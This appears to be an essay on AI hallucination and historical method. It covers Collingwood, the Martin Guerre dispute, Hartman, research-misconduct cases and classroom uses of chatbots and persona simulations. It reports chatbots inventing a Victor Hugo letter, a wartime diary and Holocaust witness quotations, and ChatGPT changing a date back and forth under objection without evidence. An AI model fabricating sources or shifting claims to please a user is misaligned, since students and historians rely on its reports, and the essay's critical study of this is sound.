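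In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues isolated the effect by giving Whisper sounds that contained no speech. The large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), often in the style of subtitles or as repeated acknowledgments. The usual word error rate cannot measure this because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. Barański and colleagues compiled a list of the most common invented phrases so that software could remove them. Such a filter might also delete something the speaker said, so historians still have to check important passages against the recording.

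### Checking a daybook with its own arithmetic

Transcriptions of account books can be checked with arithmetic, which most documents don't allow. In November 2026, Humphries reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model he also credits with identifying the artist of the 1808 sketchbook, had corrected a transcription of the Shipboy & Henry daybook, a merchants' record of daily transactions. The model compared the transcription's 8,002 rows with 353 images. Over a few hours, it tested thousands of quantities, prices, subtotals and account totals against one another, and edited the transcription where it found mistakes.

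A year earlier, in *The Sugar Loaf Test*, Humphries had been impressed that Gemini 3 Pro could work in pounds, shillings and pence at all. He had also tried the daybook with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, which were less thorough than GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is striking, but he does not say how many errors it corrected, missed or introduced.

The invented ledger line shows why the method works. Six gallons at 4 shillings come to 24 shillings, or £1 4s at 20 shillings to the pound. If the transcription has £1 9s, the line no longer adds up. Because the clerk calculated the total from the quantity and the price, it can be used to check both figures without relying on which words are common in English. Prose rarely allows a check like this. "Now paid" is as natural as "not paid", and a model that checks a sentence by how likely it is uses the same patterns that may have caused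 the error. Dates in a diary normally run in order, which allows a weaker check.

Checking the sums doesn't catch every transcription error. Changing "Marsh" to "March" leaves the sum intact, although a total for Marsh's account elsewhere in the book might then come up £1 4s short. Changing four gallons at 6 shillings to six gallons at 4 shillings also leaves the total the same. Clerks made mistakes too, and a model that changed figures until every sum worked would erase them. When a sum fails, someone has to check the image to see whether the clerk or the model got it wrong.

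## How historians separate reconstruction from invention

If damp had destroyed the total in the merchant's ledger line, a historian could still restore it, because six gallons at 4 shillings a gallon come to £1 4s. If the customer's name were lost instead, the historian would need other evidence to restore it, such as a letter about the debt. Writing "Marsh" without such evidence would be invention. Historians have argued since antiquity about how to tell reconstruction from invention, and their answers can also be used to judge what a language model writes.

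### What Thucydides did with speeches

Thucydides, an Athenian general, wrote a history of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. In book 1, chapter 22, he explains how he handled speeches. He had heard some and had reports of others, but neither he nor his informants could remember the exact words. He wrote what he thought each speaker needed to say in the situation, keeping as close as he could to the general sense of the real speech. He was stricter about events, comparing different accounts instead of relying on the first witness he met or on his own impressions. The accounts differed because witnesses took sides or forgot.

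Thucydides' two aims for speeches can conflict, since people do not always say what the situation needs. Scholars still disagree about how much of the funeral speech he attributes to Pericles is Pericles' own. In chapter 22 he at least warns readers not to rely on the exact words. But the warning covers all the speeches at once, so nobody can tell from it which sentences he remembered and which he composed. A modern historian could not mix the two inside quotation marks, which Greek writers did not have and readers now take to mean exact words.

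ChatGPT's letter from Victor Hugo was a composition of this sort, written to suit its occasion, but it was not based on a remembered letter and carried no warning that it was invented. Chatbots that play historical figures for students pose the same problem.

### Caesar's journey to Gaul

The best-known modern account of the distinction comes from a 1935 lecture by the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood, in *The Idea of History*. He argued that historians leave things out, reject some of what they read, and fill gaps, rather than simply repeating what reliable authorities say. If the sources place Caesar in Rome on one day and in Gaul on a later day, historians add "with a perfectly good conscience" that he travelled between them. If they also added the names of people he met on the road and what he said to them, they would be writing a historical novel.

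Inferring Caesar's journey and inventing his conversation with an innkeeper both take imagination, but the evidence requires only the journey. Collingwood compares this inference to seeing a ship in one place and, five minutes later, in another. The observer has to imagine the ship in the positions between.

Collingwood argued that plausibility is not enough to establish that something happened. An earlier philosopher, F. H. Bradley, had proposed that historians test a report by asking whether such things happen in their own experience. Collingwood replied that this shows only what could have happened, and that a good historical novel would pass the test. The same objection applies to the wartime diary that Gemini invented in Sand's test. The diary was convincing because someone on Saipan could have kept one like it, but that did not show that the diary existed.

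Collingwood gives historians three rules that novelists can ignore. Historians must place events in real time and space. Their account must be consistent with itself and with everything else known about the one historical world. And they must be able to justify it from evidence, meaning something people can perceive now, such as a page or a building. A letter invented by a language model can have a date and a place, and may not contradict anything known, but it fails the third rule because there is no actual letter to examine.

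Collingwood also warns against documents that turn up too conveniently. Suppose a historian has concluded that Henry VII murdered the Princes in the Tower and then finds a signed confession. Collingwood says the historian must still find out whether the confession is genuine, even though it would settle the case in a detective story. Abbattista followed this advice by searching the newspapers for Hugo's letter.

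However, Collingwood's standard is too strict for most history. He allows only what the evidence makes necessary, and little beyond the bare fact of Caesar's journey is necessary. Caesar's route and pace are matters of probability. Collingwood's own practice also shows a danger in relying on a coherent picture, since a historian could use a strong enough one to dismiss a good deal of evidence that doesn't fit. The Roman biographer Suetonius reports that Nero once meant to withdraw from Britain. Collingwood rejects this because it does not fit the account of Nero's policy that he has built from Tacitus, though he admits that no better source contradicts it.

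### The dispute over Martin Guerre

Historians tested these limits in a famous argument about the case of Martin Guerre, a French peasant who left his wife, Bertrande de Rols, in the village of Artigat in the sixteenth century. Eight years later Arnaud du Tilh arrived, claimed to be Martin, and lived with her for more than three years. Martin's uncle Pierre then accused Arnaud of being an impostor. The court at Toulouse was close to accepting Arnaud's claim when the real Martin appeared, with a wooden leg, and Arnaud was hanged in 1560. Jean de Coras, one of the judges, wrote the main account and portrayed Bertrande as an innocent victim.

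The historian Natalie Zemon Davis worked on a film of the story and then published her own version, *The Return of Martin Guerre*, in 1983. She thought the film strayed from the record and left no room for the "perhapses" that historians need when evidence is poor. In her preface, quoted in the student essay *Entering the Theater of History*, she described working on the film as "generating not proofs, but historical possibilities". She called her book "in part my invention", but said it was held tightly in check by the voices of the past. She departed from Coras mainly by arguing that Bertrande realised the man was not Martin and helped him pass as her husband.

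Robert Finlay (1988), in *The Refashioning of Martin Guerre*, replied that this Bertrande was an invention. The court heard 180 witnesses from a bitterly divided village, and apparently none of them suggested that she was an accomplice. He also attacked the book's inference that a wife could not mistake "the touch of the man on the woman". Bertrande and Martin did not manage to have sex for about the first nine years of their marriage, and he left when their son was a few months old. She therefore had only a few months' experience of him, eight years before the impostor arrived. Finlay asked where reconstruction stops and invention begins. He accepted that speculation is part of a historian's ordinary work, but insisted that it give way to the documents.

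Davis (1988), in *On the Lame*, answered in the same issue of the *American Historical Review* that this was precisely the question she had hoped readers would ask. She said her case rested on four grounds:

- Arnaud greeted villagers by name and reminded them of things they had done together years before, which suggests that someone had coached him.
- Many witnesses said that his build was quite different from Martin's.
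- Bertrande's behaviour between the first accusations and her decision to become a plaintiff pointed to collusion.
- So did her testimony at Toulouse, which helped Arnaud to persuade the court.

Davis also had a source that she said Finlay had not seen. Guillaume Le Sueur, a law clerk for another of the judges, reported that Bertrande hesitated and turned away when she first met Arnaud at an inn. She embraced him only after he recalled what they had said on their wedding night and mentioned the white hose he had left in a chest. She explained that his beard had made him hard to recognise.

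Davis's grounds make collusion a reasonable possibility but do not prove it. Before his execution, Arnaud named two friends of Martin who had given him information. If Bertrande believed him, she would also have talked about the neighbours and so coached him without knowing it. Davis allows that the help could have been tacit, but she is less careful at the crucial point, where she writes that Bertrande "must have realized the difference".

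Davis also used an argument much like Finlay's against a graduate seminar at the University of Iowa, which had proposed that everyone who mattered in Artigat was in on the imposture from the start. Davis doubted it because somebody would surely have mentioned such a plot at the trial. She was not being inconsistent, since this silence is stronger evidence against a conspiracy of a whole village than against one between two people, but it is still some evidence against her own account. Davis and Finlay also disagree about what the court suspected. Davis says the judges suspected Bertrande of collusion, while Finlay says they jailed her on suspicion of falsely accusing her real husband.

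The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg defended Davis in a postscript to the Italian edition of her book, and later reprinted the postscript in English in *Threads and Traces*. He argued that a judge who cannot resolve a doubt has to acquit, whereas a historian can treat the doubt as a reason to study what people in that place and time could have done. On this view, the inheritance customs and marriage contracts that Davis used help show what Bertrande could have done. Ginzburg also pointed to the many places where Davis writes "perhaps" or "one may presume", which let readers see when she moves from proof to possibility.

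His defence works best where those words appear. Davis conceded that, to make the book read like a detective story, she had put most of her evidence for the story of the imposture in the notes and had seldom discussed its strength there. A patient specialist can reconstruct her reasoning from the notes, but an ordinary reader may finish the book thinking that the documents show Bertrande's guilt.

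### Whether the story itself is made

Hayden White, an American theorist of history, took the argument further in *Metahistory* (1973) and later essays. He argued that events have no beginning, end or hero until historians cast them as a particular kind of story, such as tragedy, comedy, romance or satire. He called historical narratives verbal fictions whose contents are "as much invented as found". The Guerre case fits his argument well. Coras told it as the ruin of a clever swindler, Davis told it as the end of an invented marriage, and Finlay complained that her version resembled a historical romance. All three agree that Arnaud lived with Bertrande and that the court condemned him.

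White was writing about the shape of a narrative, and his argument does not leave historians free to decide whether Arnaud was hanged. He accepted this limit in a later debate about the Holocaust, writing that historians could appeal to the facts to reject a comic account of Nazi Germany. Ginzburg answered him in the essay "Just One Witness", arguing that scepticism about historical truth leaves historians with little to say to people who deny that the Holocaust happened.

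In a 1998 interview in *The New History*, Pallares-Burke asked Ginzburg about critics who counted his work and Davis's book as postmodernist. He replied "Not at all", because he wanted to keep history and fiction as distinct as possible. In his view, evidence is more like a distorting glass than an open window on the past or a wall that blocks it, and the historian's job is to work out how the glass distorts. For example, Coras's low opinion of women's judgement distorts his account of Bertrande, and a historian can allow for that.

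An invented document gives a historian nothing of this kind to work with. A historian can ask why Coras wrote as he did and what he wanted his readers to believe. The diary Gemini invented can reveal something about Gemini and the texts it learned from, but nothing about what anyone saw on Saipan. White's argument therefore does little to justify a hallucinated source, because it concerns how historians choose between stories about a trial, and they need evidence of the trial before they can choose.

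### Hartman's imagined friendship

Some people left so little trace that even Davis's methods cannot recover them. Hartman's *Venus in Two Acts* (2008) is about two enslaved girls who died aboard the slave ship *Recovery*. The captain, John Kimber, stood trial in 1792 for murdering both, and the jury acquitted him. One of the girls appears in the trial record only as a name, Venus, and a few remarks about her health.

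Hartman, an American scholar of slavery, had given Venus two sentences in her earlier book *Lose Your Mother*. In the essay she explains why she stopped there: "I feared what I might invent, and it would have been a romance." She then describes the scene she would have liked to write, in which one girl holds and comforts the other as she dies. She repeatedly qualifies the scene with "if I could have" and "it might have been possible", and undercuts it by adding that a slave ship made no allowance for grief.

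Hartman calls this method critical fabulation. She told the artist and writer Rhea Dillon in an interview that she came to the term belatedly, to describe what she had done in *Lose Your Mother*. Wendt Höjer, in *The Past isn’t What it Used to Be*, quotes her description of it as history "written with and against the archive". Hartman bases the writing on archival research and uses the subjunctive, the grammar of wishes and doubts, to present what might have happened. She also holds that a writer must respect what nobody can know, and must refuse to fill the gaps or give the story a comforting end.

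These limits are easy to lose in quotation. Hartman's imagined scene includes a sailor who sees the two girls and later says they were friends. A few lines on, she makes clear that she is describing the temptation to fabricate a witness. Quoting the sentence about the sailor without that context would turn an openly imagined witness into false evidence. A student taking careless notes could do this, and so could a language model summarising the essay.

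Hartman does not ask anyone to believe that the friendship existed, and she tells readers exactly how little the trial record contains. Some historians will still think she goes too far, because a vivid scene can stay with a reader long after the warnings have faded. Gemini's account of the Saipan diary presented its story as fact and did not tell readers the limits of its evidence.

### The profession's rules and how people enforce them

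The American Historical Association's *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023) says that historians "do not fabricate evidence". It says that people who invent, alter, ignore, remove or destroy evidence make it hard for other historians to trust them again. An undetected counterfeit also damages later work that relies on it. Historians should leave a clear trail to their sources, note any change they make to a source, and report evidence that goes against their own interpretation. Their notes should carefully separate exact quotation from paraphrase.

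Historians may still interpret the evidence. The Association expects them to have a point of view and to disagree, sometimes even about basic facts, because the record is so fragmentary. Its statement generally leaves plagiarism investigations to employers. In the cases below, universities, publishers and prize-givers took most of the action, usually after other scholars had checked the sources. The Association published separate principles on AI in 2025.

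#### Michael Bellesiles

Michael Bellesiles's *Arming America* (2000) argued that guns were uncommon in the United States before the Civil War. Part of his evidence came from probate inventories, lists of the property people left when they died. The book won the Bancroft Prize, one of the highest honours for American history. Other researchers then tried to reproduce his counts and failed. He had cited inventories from San Francisco that, as far as anyone could establish, had burned after the earthquake of 1906. He said a flood in his office had ruined many of his notes.

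Emory University, Bellesiles's employer, appointed three outside historians to investigate. In their 2002 report, they said they could not prove that he had invented the California research, but they seriously questioned his scholarly integrity. Bellesiles had also told critics that he left out an earlier scholar's data from the eve of the Revolution because it showed unusually many guns. He had presented his table as covering those years, and the committee regarded the omission as misrepresentation. Bellesiles denied wrongdoing and resigned. Columbia University took back the prize, and his publisher dropped the book.

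Nobody could retrace his work, and his explanations did not match what he had printed. That was enough for the committee to reach a judgement without proving what he had intended or whether every missing record had once existed.

#### Kerri Greenidge

Public accounts of the recent dispute over Kerri Greenidge's *The Grimkes* (2022) mix accusations with decisions. The book, which won the American Historical Association's Joan Kelly prize, is about a slave-owning family from which two sisters, Sarah and Angelina Grimke, broke away to become abolitionists. In July 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Greenidge no longer worked at Tufts University, where she had been an associate professor. Young quotes the report at length in *Kerri K. Greenidge Author of “The Grimkes” on Abolitionist Family Let Go*.

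According to that report, the historian Myra Glenn wrote in a March 2024 review that Greenidge often lacked evidence for major claims, made many factual errors and left out necessary endnotes. One dispute concerns the mob that burned Pennsylvania Hall in Philadelphia in 1838. Greenidge wrote that the Grimke sisters led thousands of women in prayer and helped them escape from the burning building. Glenn objected that many sources show the hall was empty, because the abolitionists had cancelled their meeting for fear of violence.

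These are a reviewer's allegations, although anyone can check the one about Pennsylvania Hall. UnHerd (2026) reports that the publisher no longer lists the book on its website and that the Association has removed Greenidge's name in connection with the prize. Those decisions do not show which passages, if any, an investigator found to be invented. Stoll says in *Black Historian Cries Racism After Scholars Call Out Fabricated Citations* that the book cited sources that did not exist. That is more serious than Glenn's charge that endnotes are missing, because a writer can leave out a reference to a real letter.

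Greenidge told the *Times* that the scrutiny of her work was racially motivated. Critics may well choose their targets unfairly, and few prize-winning books receive this much checking. But historians can use the sources from 1838 to determine whether anyone was inside Pennsylvania Hall, whatever the critics' motives.

#### C. W. Howell

A third case involved one sentence in *Designer Science* (2025), C. W. Howell's history of the intelligent design movement. Howell wrote that the biochemist Michael Behe, who supports intelligent design, had "confessed" in court that its plausibility depends on how far one believes in God. Howell put the words in quotation marks, but Behe had never said them.

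Casey Luskin (2026) traced the origin of the sentence in a letter to the publisher, New York University Press. He is not neutral, since he works for the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design and has Behe as a fellow, but he reproduces the documents. In a 2001 article Behe wrote that the argument for design is "less plausible to those for whom God's existence is in question". Lawyers opposing intelligent design in a 2005 court case, *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, summarised this in a brief. The judge copied their summary into his ruling almost word for word, italicised part of it and wrote "emphasis added", a phrase normally used for quotations. Howell mistook the judge's words for Behe's and reported them as Behe's testimony in court.

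Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* reports that the press withdrew the book, said it was destroying its stock, and plans to issue a corrected edition. Howell said he had misread the ruling and welcomed the chance to correct the mistake.

Behe seems to have overstated his objection when he called the quotation the opposite of his views, since the lawyers' summary is fairly close to what he wrote in 2001, and he told the court that the passage was correct as written. But he was describing how people react to the argument, and he went on to say that scientists should set such considerations aside. A paraphrase with a reference to the article would have let readers judge this for themselves, whereas the quotation marks attributed to Behe a confession he never made.

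This misattribution shows that people can, without a chatbot, make the kind of error that readers now associate with chatbots. Unlike chatbot errors, this one had an origin that Luskin could trace back through a ruling, a brief and an article.

### Four questions to ask of a detail

These texts and cases suggest four questions about any detail in an account of the past. The first, from Collingwood and Finlay, is whether evidence constrains the detail or the writer could just as easily have put something else. The second, from Davis and Hartman, is whether the writer marks inferences as inferences. The third, based on the Association's rule about a clear trail, is whether a reader can trace the detail to its evidence. The fourth is whether further evidence could correct it. Collingwood thought that no historical result is final, and Howell's book shows what correction involves in practice.

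Bertrande's meeting with Arnaud at the inn is a good test case. The sentences below were written as examples, and the last is a hypothetical answer from a language model.

| Sentence | Constrained by evidence? | Marked as inference? | Traceable? | Open to correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Le Sueur reports that Bertrande turned away from the man at first." | Yes | Not needed, since it reports a source | Yes | Yes, by rereading Le Sueur |
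| "Her hesitation suggests that she may have kept some doubt about him." | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a better reading of the same evidence |
| "That night she whispered to her mother that he was not Martin." | No | No | No | Hardly, since it rests on nothing |
| "In her deposition she told the judges, 'I knew his voice was wrong'", followed by a shelfmark in Toulouse | No | No | In appearance only | Yes, if someone looks for the file |

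Adding "perhaps" would not turn the whisper to her mother into history. Nothing in the record points to such a conversation, so the word would only make it honest fiction. Similarly, Hartman's scene on the *Recovery* goes beyond the evidence, but it is not fabrication, because she acknowledges that it does.

The imaginary deposition should worry a historian more than the whisper, even though its shelfmark makes it look more credible. Davis wrote without the full depositions, which as far as she knew do not survive, and a statement like this would settle her argument with Finlay in one line. It is as convenient as Collingwood's signed confession. A historian would have to ask the archive for the file, and until somebody had seen it, the quotation would have no value as evidence.

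Openness to correction also means changing a claim because of evidence, not just because someone objects. ChatGPT changed the date of Hugo's letter and then changed it back when Abbattista objected, without basing either change on evidence. Howell's correction, by contrast, depended on a ruling that he, Luskin and the publisher could all read.

A language model can pass this test, because the questions apply to a sentence and its support regardless of who or what wrote it. If the model had searched for Le Sueur's pamphlet, quoted it accurately, given the page and added that it had found no deposition, its answer would be as good as the first sentence in the table.

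A sentence can pass the tests of tracing, marking and correction and still be false. Le Sueur may have misheard the testimony, and Bertrande may have lied to the court. Davis and Finlay both cite their evidence and argue openly from it, but they cannot both be right about her. Davis's book does well on tracing and correction but less well on marking, at least where she uses "must have" to mean "may have". Bellesiles's gun counts failed on tracing, regardless of which records he had actually seen.

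### Do historians not fill gaps too?

Someone might object that it is unfair to condemn a chatbot for filling gaps when historians do the same. Historians fill in Caesar's journey, Thucydides composed speeches, and Davis called part of her own book invention.

The comparison describes the activity correctly but leaves out what limits it. In describing Bertrande's life, Davis had to account for Le Sueur's report, regional customs and the court's verdict, and Finlay could use the same records to dispute her account. When Gemini supplied the first line of the Saipan diary, it drew on what people usually write about Saipan. That material had no connection with the diarist Sand had asked about, so it could not limit what Gemini said about her.

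The objection does apply to historians who fill gaps badly. A biographer who writes that a queen "felt a chill of foreboding", with no letter or diary to support it, has done what the model did, and readers often accept it as style. Historians check such sentences unevenly. Howell's misquotation was discovered because a reader from the opposing side thought it did not sound like Behe, and a misquotation of someone without an institute to defend him might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

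### Can something without intentions fabricate?

Another objection is to the word "fabricated". To fabricate evidence normally means to make it up on purpose, and the Association mentions fabrication alongside forgery and fraud. On the usual view, a language model does not intend to deceive anyone about the past. Calling its output fabricated may therefore accuse the model of something it cannot do and distract people from the company that built it or the person who used it.

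This is a good reason not to call a model dishonest, but a weaker reason to avoid the word "fabrication" for what it produces. The US government's policy on research misconduct defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Under a separate test, the policy counts fabrication as misconduct only if the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The policy was written for scientists, but the distinction is useful for historians too. Luskin makes it when he calls the Behe quotation fabricated and, in the same letter, says he trusts that nobody did it intentionally.

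A milder word such as "misquotation" is reasonable for Howell's error, because he had a real ruling in front of him. Readers of Retraction Watch argued over whether "misquoting" was too weak, and one commenter found his explanation completely believable. "Misquotation" fits less well when there is no document, because it implies an original that somebody got wrong.

Collingwood held that historians are responsible for every statement they accept, including those they take from an authority, and the same applies to statements they take from a chatbot. If a historian prints the imaginary deposition, only the historian can be guilty of misconduct, and whether they are depends on what they checked and what they told their readers. Whatever anyone intended, a student who travels to Toulouse to read the deposition will not find it.

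## History teaching: student work and simulated historical figures

Few students will travel to an archive to check that a document exists. A first-year student facing a deadline is more likely to judge a source by how it reads, and invented sources read well. Students encounter them when they use chatbots for research and essays, and when a school or museum offers a simulation of a historical figure.

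### What a novice has to go on

When historians catch an invention, it is often because it conflicts with what they already know. Abbattista, for example, knew that Victor Hugo had no reason to flatter Napoleon III. A student new to the subject lacks this kind of knowledge, which is why Waddington thinks only people who hardly need a chatbot will notice its failures.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students often rely on intuition instead of checking systematically. But checking can fail too. In Science News Explores' *Don’t trust AI for help with citations, science-fair judges warn*, DeLuca describes merging two real citations into a false one and searching Google for it. The AI summary at the top of the results called it "a real article", which might well have led a student who looked it up to cite it.

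A real reference may also be irrelevant. University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes chemistry students who checked references that AI had given them. Only 58% of the references they confirmed as real were relevant to the essay.

Even students who know there are errors to find may miss them. Dang and Nguyen, in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, describe graded coursework in which 211 econometrics students at King's College London had to identify hallucinations in answers from ChatGPT 3.5. They mostly report that 20% succeeded, though one sentence gives 20% as the share who failed. If 20% succeeded, four in five missed errors in a subject they were studying. An invented letter would probably be harder to catch than these errors, which the students could check against their course material.

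### Comparing a chatbot with the reading

Several history departments have had students criticise a chatbot's work. *Enhancing Critical Thinking through GenAI* (Waddington, 2025) describes a nine-week strand of seminars for first-years at Leeds. The first three weeks cover how the models work, the university's rules and the ethics of using AI. In weeks four and five, students look at where the models fail at history, including the *Mein Kampf* passage that Gemini credited to Liddell Hart. They then reword prompts and compare the answers, and in week seven they draw up criteria for judging a chatbot's output. The last two weeks cover employment and responsible use.

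The *Mein Kampf* demonstration works because the teacher knows where the passage comes from. Students learn that a model can misidentify a text, but the demonstration doesn't show whether they would catch a similar error on a subject nobody has prepared for them.

In *Piloting responsible and effective use of generative AI in undergraduate History Teaching*, Clayton, Altink and Wilson (2025) tried a shorter exercise with ten second-year seminar groups at York. Each group first discussed a question using the set reading. The tutor then put the question to Google Gemini, the class assessed the answer, and pairs of students tried to improve it by rewording the question. They found the answers superficial and biased towards great events and individuals, and some were plausible but wrong. Gemini also struggled to give references, and rewording the question took time without reliably helping.

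In a second exercise, which some groups had no time for, Gemini suggested dissertation topics. Students thought it was a fair starting point, but it struggled to produce focused, researchable questions. It also did not adequately distinguish primary from secondary sources, which is a serious weakness for a student who needs evidence from the period.

The best feature of the York exercise was its order, which gave students something to compare the answer with before they saw it. The accompanying survey is less useful because its respondents may not represent the other students. Only 15% of the second-years replied, and half of those strongly opposed generative AI.

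First-year students in a European history course at the University of Amsterdam read and discussed a set of texts, then questioned the university's chatbot about them using a prepared prompt. *Prompting the Past*, by Lajosi, Colsenet and colleagues, reports that the chatbot's account left out Romani groups, Jews, European Muslims, eastern Europe and Scandinavia. A student who had seen only the chatbot's version could easily have missed these omissions.

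The Amsterdam article, which students helped to write, also mistakenly compares generative AI to a "super archive" that retrieves and rearranges files. A student who believes this may assume that a letter the model invented must be somewhere in the archive.

Moses and West (2025), in *Using Large Learning Models in the History Classroom*, describe an exercise at Edinburgh that counted towards the grade. About 45 third-year students had a chatbot write 500 words on the divorce scandal of King Lothar and Queen Theutberga, then wrote 1,500 words criticising the result. Some checked the text line by line and found specific mistakes, but they often overlooked the chatbot's tendency to condemn medieval trial by ordeal as superstitious and unfair, a modern judgement that does not explain why people used it.

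Moses ran a similar exercise at Sheffield with eight master's students. Of those who answered a survey, 20% (one student) found AI useful for learning about the past and 80% (four students) found the exercise useful. These counts are inferred from the percentages, which in a class of eight are possible only with five respondents.

### Does training help students catch inventions?

These reports are mostly impressions from teachers and students. Nobody appears to have measured whether history students detect fabricated sources better after training.

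One of the few studies to observe behaviour comes from outside history. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*, Li, Liu and colleagues followed 19 high-school students through a 2.5-hour lesson on hallucination in June 2025. Before and after the lesson, the students answered questions about current events and looked for links to support one side of a debate. Afterwards they took far more precautions with the factual questions, but hardly changed how they looked for sources.

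All of them had said before the lesson that they knew models could be wrong, so ignorance of the risk can't have been the main obstacle. Li and colleagues compare the gap to online privacy, which people say they value but do little to protect. The lesson helped least with citations, which is still a concern for history teachers even though the class was small and the task was not historical.

Some teachers provoke a hallucination on purpose. *Teaching History with ChatGPT*, in which Lovell describes using AI exercises with more than 100 history students at the University of Utah, suggests asking about a great war between dragons and fairies in 1732. This demonstrates hallucination quickly, but students can tell that the war is invented without looking it up. A made-up letter from a real politician would be better practice because they would have to check it.

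Critique exercises also depend on the model making mistakes, and the best models now make fewer. In *No more muddling through*, Humphries (2026) gave Claude Cowork, an AI agent running the Fable 5 model, an old assignment from a course on the First World War, along with six of his own books and several articles. The agent chose shell shock as its subject, found more sources online and wrote a research paper with notes. Humphries checked the block quotations and a sample of the page numbers, and all were correct. He found the paper dull but would have given it an A or A+.

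Humphries had made the task easier by supplying good sources, and he could easily check the result because he had written many of them. Even so, students in a seminar designed to catch false quotations might find none in a paper like this. He notes that the best models require subscriptions of $100 to $200 a month. A student using a free chatbot may hand in invented references while a classmate with a subscription hands in accurate ones, and it's possible that neither has read anything. Humphries therefore wants teachers to assess how students weigh evidence and build an argument through conversation and successive drafts, instead of inferring these skills from the finished paper.

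### How a persona produces testimony

A chatbot that speaks as a historical person invents by design. A developer or teacher tells the model whom to play, how to talk and often which subject to stick to, usually in a prompt the student can't see. The model then answers each question with something that person could plausibly have said.

An ordinary chatbot can answer that historians disagree about whether Bertrande de Rols knew that Arnaud was an impostor. A chatbot playing Bertrande has to answer as someone who knows the truth. Whether it confesses, denies it or changes the subject, its reply is invented testimony. Speaking in the first person, it also can't use Davis's "perhaps", because Bertrande would not need to guess at her own thoughts.

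Instructions can keep a persona within its period. Education Week (2025) describes an Agatha Christie chatbot that declined to name a favourite Marvel film because the films came after her time, and offered to talk about her travels or writing process instead. Pupils can recognise an anachronism like that themselves, but an invented memory of a real journey would be harder to notice because it would fit the period.

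### Anne Frank and Joseph Goebbels

Futurism, a technology news site, described an Anne Frank chatbot from the education company SchoolAI as vague and unnervingly uplifting after the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann had experimented with it. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) largely concedes this. The company had told the model to keep its answers short, stay in character and focus on a theme. When a user asked "Who killed you?", the persona replied, without mentioning the Nazis, that it had died of illness in a concentration camp, and then talked about building a better future.

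SchoolAI changed the instructions so that its personas address hard questions directly and add notes outside the character. The new answer names Bergen-Belsen, and a bracketed note names the Nazi regime. But the persona still describes its own death and then adds, "Despite the tragedy, I believed in the goodness of people." In July 1944, about three weeks before her arrest, Frank wrote in her diary that she still believed people were good at heart. The chatbot applies that belief to Bergen-Belsen, which she never had the chance to write about.

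An earlier chatbot from the Anne Frank House gave information about Anne Frank's life and visiting the museum, according to The Forward's *Anne Frank House, Facebook Partner On Chat-Bot With Teenage Diarist*. A chatbot can give this information without claiming to be her.

*AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, describes an app called Historical Figures that let users talk to simulated versions of leading Nazis. The simulated Goebbels claimed that he had not been intentionally involved in the Holocaust and had tried to prevent violence against Jews. Because the real Goebbels was a propagandist who might well have told such a lie, a pupil can't tell whether the model is imitating his dishonesty or has the history wrong.

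The report also warns about ordinary chatbots. ChatGPT invented a "Holocaust by drowning", apparently by analogy with "Holocaust by bullets", a term for the mass shootings. Google's Bard answered questions about the 1941 massacres at Liubar, in Ukraine, with details from the better-known killings at Babyn Yar, much as Gemini later filled a schoolgirl's diary with the battle of Saipan. Bard also made up quotations from witnesses. These systems are now old, but better models will not remove another danger Makhortykh raises, that deniers can dismiss real recordings of survivors as AI-generated once people know that anyone can fake testimony.

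Dimensions in Testimony, a USC Shoah Foundation project, is safer because it plays only answers that survivors recorded in advance. The software picks the recording that best fits a visitor's question. If the match is poor, the visitor hears the survivor's real answer to a different question.

### Founders with a script

The best-known AI historical figures in the United States are videos rather than chatbots. Michigan Public's *'Founders Museum' from White House and PragerU blurs history, AI-generated fiction* (2025) describes an exhibition with more than 40 of them, which the conservative nonprofit PragerU made with the White House. In The Daily Signal's *PragerU Created Exhibit for White House with the Help of Production AI*, PragerU's chief executive, Marissa Streit, says that visitors scan a box beside a portrait and the figure begins to talk. 404 Media's *I Visited the ‘Freedom Truck’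 to Meet PragerU’s AI Slop Founders* reports that six trucks carry similar videos and that most of the material is aimed at children.

In one video, John Adams says that facts do not care about our feelings, a version of a phrase that the commentator and PragerU presenter Ben Shapiro often uses. Gizmodo's *Trump's New History Exhibit Features Fake Quotes From AI-Generated Founding Fathers* points out that the captions have "your feelings" instead. Adams did tell a jury in 1770 that "facts are stubborn things", and the scriptwriters may have meant to paraphrase this loosely.

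Streit told NPR that the portrayals are careful interpretations based on letters, speeches and other writings. Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association objected that they mix the figures' surviving words with a scriptwriter's, and that viewers can't always tell which is which. A textbook can legitimately paraphrase because its author writes in the third person, but a child who watches Adams say the line will reasonably think he really said it.

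The scripts can also make historical figures blander than they were. The historian Karin Wulf complained that the video of the writer Mercy Otis Warren has her make mild remarks about patriotism and liberty. Warren actually compared America to "a restless, vigorous, luxurious youth" who had left a parent's authority too soon. A more accurate language model would not fix this, because people chose what the figures would say.

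### The case for role-play

History teachers used role-play long before chatbots. The American Historical Association has published a teacher's account of Reacting to the Past, a series of carefully researched games in which students debate and negotiate in character while the instructor acts as gamemaster. Students invent speeches in these games too, but nobody treats the speeches as fabricated evidence, because students know that a classmate is speaking. They also have to work out what a loyalist in New York might have argued, whereas a persona chatbot generates the argument for them.

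Defenders can reply that a simulation gets students to ask questions they would never put to a textbook. GBH's *How one teacher uses artificial intelligence in his Boston classroom* (2023) describes eleventh-graders asking Genghis Khan and Confucius about Asia's economic systems. One of them, Fatima Koumbassa, was delighted to "actually ask a person questions" and thought the answers better than a textbook's. Her enthusiasm is a good argument for the method, but the answers came from a chatbot. EdSurge's *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?* (2024) reports that some educators fear such chatbots will leave students less time for the raw materials of history.

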